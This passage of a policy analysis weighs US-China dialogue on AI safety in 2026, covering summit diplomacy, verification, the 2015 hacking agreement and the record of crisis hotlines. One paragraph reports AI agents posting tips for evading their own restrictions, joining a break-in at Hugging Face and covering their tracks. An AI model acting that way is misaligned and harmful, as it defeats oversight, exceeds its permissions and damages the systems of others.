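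### Did the November exchange take place?

Under the September texts, another exchange on AI was due in November at the latest, but it is not clear that it took place. The Chinese readout of 19 November does not record a separate session of AI officials, and neither do the reports of Bessent's interview and Trump's press conference the next day. No source shows who attended such a session or what they discussed.

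Officials may still have met about AI. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, but China's Commerce Ministry didn't announce it until 19 November, according to Ng. An AI meeting could have gone unannounced for as long, or longer if the two sides wanted to discuss test results or recent accidents in private.

The governments could also count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Bessent had said on 10 November that their meeting would advance the dialogue. The quoted parts of his speech do not announce a scheduled round of talks, though the Straits Times's summary, "a new Shenzhen dialogue", suggests one. If the November exchange consisted only of the hour between Trump and Xi, they also had to cover trade, Taiwan, Iran and drugs in that time, and the engineers who could have compared testing methods did not take part.

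### What was expected in Miami

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, which Trump was to host at his golf resort near Miami. Trade was the urgent issue, because the two governments had extended their tariff truce only to 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the summit, and still had to complete matching tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expected the leaders to take up both matters in Miami. BigGo Finance wrote that the presidents had already agreed in Shenzhen to continue the truce, but Bessent gave no specifics on trade after the meeting.

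Reuters mentioned no AI business planned for the G20 summit in Miami. The United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any such business would probably fall to the presidents' private meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". The presidents could use the meeting to continue the work begun in Shenzhen by putting the commitment on military decisions in writing or naming the officials who would answer the incident channel.

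## Are such talks worth holding?

The talks are probably worth holding, because the United States gives up little by holding them and they could prevent some dangerous mistakes. So far Washington has not restricted any American developer or eased its chip controls for the sake of the talks. Earlier agreements suggest that China may keep a narrow promise if outsiders can detect a breach, but they give much less reason to expect a quick answer from Beijing in a crisis.

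### The case for talking

American senators from both parties were receptive to talks. After the Beijing summit, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that the two leading innovators in AI needed to discuss its limits because both would face threats from it. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see the details. In September, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators went further and asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

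The best reply to Lankford is that shared dangers often fail to produce cooperation. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations made this point about hacking in his 2016 piece *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. He thought both countries wanted to keep hacking tools from non-state actors and protect the global financial system, which were also Bessent's two concerns ten years later. But he wrote that it was "very difficult to convert these shared concerns into concrete cooperation" while the governments distrusted each other and disagreed about how to run the internet.

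A second argument for talks is that they could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), Imran Khalid describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German software wiki and posted about 18,000 messages, including tips for evading their own restrictions. Nearly 700 of the company's agents later took part in the break-in at Hugging Face and covered their tracks. An outsider who saw only the second incident might well have suspected a government. However, neither accident set off a dispute between Washington and Beijing, so the fear of such a mistake is reasonable but not supported by a known case.

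Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, want the two governments to set up an incident channel before they need one. They argue in logogram that it would cost little and that officials should not have to improvise during an emergency. One objection is that China has often ignored the channels it already has.

### What could China gain?

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the clearest opponent among the senators. He told Semafor that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

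That risk depends on what American officials share, since describing testing methods reveals less than handing over test results. The United States could also learn from the talks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, mentioned learning how to "exploit" China's vulnerabilities, Chow reported. Her argument rebuts Blumenthal's only if American officials learn more than they reveal.

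China might also demand concessions for taking part. Elmgren and Koh admit it has done so with earlier channels, but they think it will have less reason to if it fears AI accidents as much as the United States does. They note that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan shows that Beijing takes such accidents seriously at home, though it may still want something in return for discussing them with Washington.

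Of the possible concessions, Congress worries most about relief from chip controls. The day before Trump met Xi, as debate over the controls continued, Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Kim held a press conference on the meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Kim could therefore support a dialogue and still watch closely what Trump gave away. Bessent's team had left the controls out of its proposal for an incident alert system, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Washington tightened the controls in November.

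China could gain time if Washington delayed restrictions to protect the talks, but the November rule is evidence against that too.

Trump raised the opposite worry, that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies. Salvador supports a deal but concedes that one that placed "undue burdens" on them could threaten innovation. He replies that the governments could choose measures that also promote innovation, but he names none. A better reply is that the published texts don't require any company to stop or slow its work. The objection would be much stronger against the formal agreement that Cantwell's group wanted.

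A dialogue run by diplomats and finance officials may produce only statements. The 2024 Geneva talks are the usual example. Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group with subgroups for technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and companies, which would write shared definitions and review each incident. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department with CAISI, the American testing centre, and China's Foreign Ministry with its internet regulator. Ministers would still be useful because they can approve exchanges that engineers cannot. But comparing the tests Bessent wants to discuss would probably need engineers in the talks.

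### What could each government check?

If both governments promised to test every frontier model before release, each could see when the other country's companies released a model, and could often test it afterwards. But neither could tell whether the other country's companies had run the promised tests beforehand, or whether managers had ignored a bad result.

The United States would have an easier time testing the other side's models because its testers can download most of the best Chinese ones. Chinese testers usually have to study the best American models through a hosted service, if the company gives them access. Neither government can test models that the other side's companies or armed forces keep to themselves, and those may be the most capable.

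| Promise | What the other government could observe | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Published test reports and the released model | Skipped tests and unpublished results |
| Withhold dangerous weights | Any weights that appear online | Private copies and secret transfers |
| Report serious accidents | Effects on its own networks | Accidents that developers contain and hide |
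| Keep humans in major military decisions | Published doctrine and some exercises | The software and orders used in an operation |

Checking a training run is harder still. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and the centre's electricity use gives some idea of its size. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and the building looks the same from outside either way. After training, the model is a set of files that someone can copy to another site.

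*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as protected whistleblowers. The aim is to confirm what the chips are doing while keeping the model confidential. Much of the equipment did not yet exist or had not been rigorously tested.

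Salvador is too confident when he writes that technical verification would let the United States make a deal "without blind trust". Verification equipment might eventually do that, but each government would first have to allow it into its best data centres. Cai Cuihong objects to foreign inspection of training data and engineering details, which suggests that Chinese consent would be hard to get.

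The proposals from 2026 mostly avoid this problem by requiring less. Elmgren and Koh want incident reports to be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. They would use other channels for attacks that investigators blame on a government. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper would concentrate on open-weight models, which both sides can test. Either plan could start without inspectors, but neither would show what a country was building in secret.

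### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent is an agreement that Barack Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. They promised that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for the benefit of its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

The American security company FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found that they had broken into networks 262 times from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 times in the United States. Segal reports that the monthly number fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But in *Redline Drawn* (2016), FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Activity dropped further before Xi's visit in September 2015, possibly because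 Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment.

The agreement therefore cannot have started the decline. FireEye thought several other things had contributed:

- Xi was bringing military hacking under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain.
- Security companies and journalists had exposed Chinese hacking groups in detail.
- The United States charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and threatened sanctions the following year.

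People working from the same evidence disagreed about how much credit to give the agreement. Kevin Mandia, the head of FireEye, told Reuters in a 2016 report carried by Fortune that the various pressures "all contributed to a positive result". An article in The Cipher Brief by a FireEye author put more weight on a steep fall that coincided with the agreement. John Carlin, then a senior Justice Department official, credited both American pressure and diplomacy. Other specialists told MIT Technology Review that commercial theft might never have been a priority for China's central leadership.

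The fall in break-ins may also overstate the fall in theft. FireEye could count only what it detected, and Segal warned that Chinese hackers might have become better at hiding. They may also have moved to other targets, since the Russian company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries almost tripled in early 2016. Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Some of them wanted information with military uses, so a break-in did not prove that China had violated the agreement.

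The US Trade Representative said the improvement did not last. In spring 2018 his office claimed that China had violated the agreement, as Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. In November it said the theft was continuing, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The office had a reason to emphasise violations, because it was using these findings to justify tariffs. The State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance.

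This history weakens the claim that talks with China are useless because nobody can check its promises. Hackers leave traces in their victims' networks, so private companies could measure Chinese behaviour without Beijing's permission. An article in Lawfare argues that such evidence can itself encourage a government to comply. The same method could help with AI-assisted attacks, but not with promises about how a company trains or tests a model, because breaking one might leave no victim and no trace.

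The agreement also led to practical contacts. By mid-2016 officials from the US Department of Homeland Security and China's Ministry of Public Security had met twice, written guidelines for requesting help on cybercrime and practised responding to hypothetical incidents. They had a hotline running by August. Segal still doubted that wider cooperation would follow, but these contacts were much like the first steps now proposed for AI. We can learn little from this case about whether talks would slow American AI firms, since the 2015 promise restricted only governments.

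### Why some hotlines worked and others did not

Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when slow messages had made the danger worse. They used it dozens of times during the Cold War, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. The first version was a telegraph link so that leaders would have time to read a message and think about their answer.

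The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. American attempts to reach Chinese officials, through these hotlines and by other means, have often failed.

| Year | Event | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
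| 2001 | Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter | The Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | Chinese seizure of an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages, then ignored them |
| 2020 | Chinese fear of an attack before the US election | A Chinese commander accepted General Mark Milley's call |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Milley and the US defence secretary could not reach their counterparts |
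| 2023 | US shooting down of a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defence minister refused the call |

Elmgren and Koh describe the calls to China in 1999 and 2001 as unanswered, while Freeman and McFarland's more detailed account shows China responding late. Either delay would be too long if an AI agent were spreading through a power company's network.

Freeman and McFarland give two main explanations. The first is that many Chinese strategists think crisis lines encourage American risk-taking, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. The second is that Chinese officials cannot say anything until their leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. In 2023 Beijing gave a different reason, saying Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

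The first explanation may apply less to AI accidents, because a warning about an escaped model does not excuse a US naval patrol near China. The second applies just as much. Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, has suggested a text-based line that would let an official confirm receipt of a message without formally answering it. Washington would then at least know that someone in Beijing had read the warning.

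The success in 2020 came when China feared an American attack and wanted to hear that none was coming. Unofficial Track 2 contacts had already passed its worries to the Pentagon. An AI incident channel may therefore work best when Beijing wants reassurance about an American system, and is less likely to work when Washington suspects China and demands an explanation. The record supports setting up the channel early and using it for routine messages, but not relying on it to stop a crisis.

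### What did Americans tell pollsters?

Supporters of the talks often cite a poll in which 77 percent backed a deal with China on AI and 9 percent opposed one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned it from the polling company Morning Consult. According to *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the company questioned 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May, just before the summit. Salvador presented the figure as evidence of support among "Americans", without mentioning that the poll covered only Republicans.

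The wording also made it easy to say yes. It began with the idea that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence". The rules would keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that "America, not China, sets the global standard". Morning Consult then asked whether respondents would support Trump "negotiating this kind of agreement". The question didn't mention any American concessions or the possibility that China might cheat. It measured support for an agreement on American terms, not for the dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to.

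Other polls show why the missing conditions matter. In 2024, America's New Majority Project found that 74 percent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over slowing down if that meant falling behind. In an April survey by Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority favored stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

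Support for dealing with China in general is broader. American Compass found in May that Americans preferred a deal for more economic cooperation to a hard line by 66 percent to 12. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reported that more than half of the public favoured cooperation and engagement with China in September. Neither result is specifically about AI, but both suggest that Trump could hold talks without much public opposition. He would find it harder to win support for an agreement that required Americans to trust China or accept a smaller lead.
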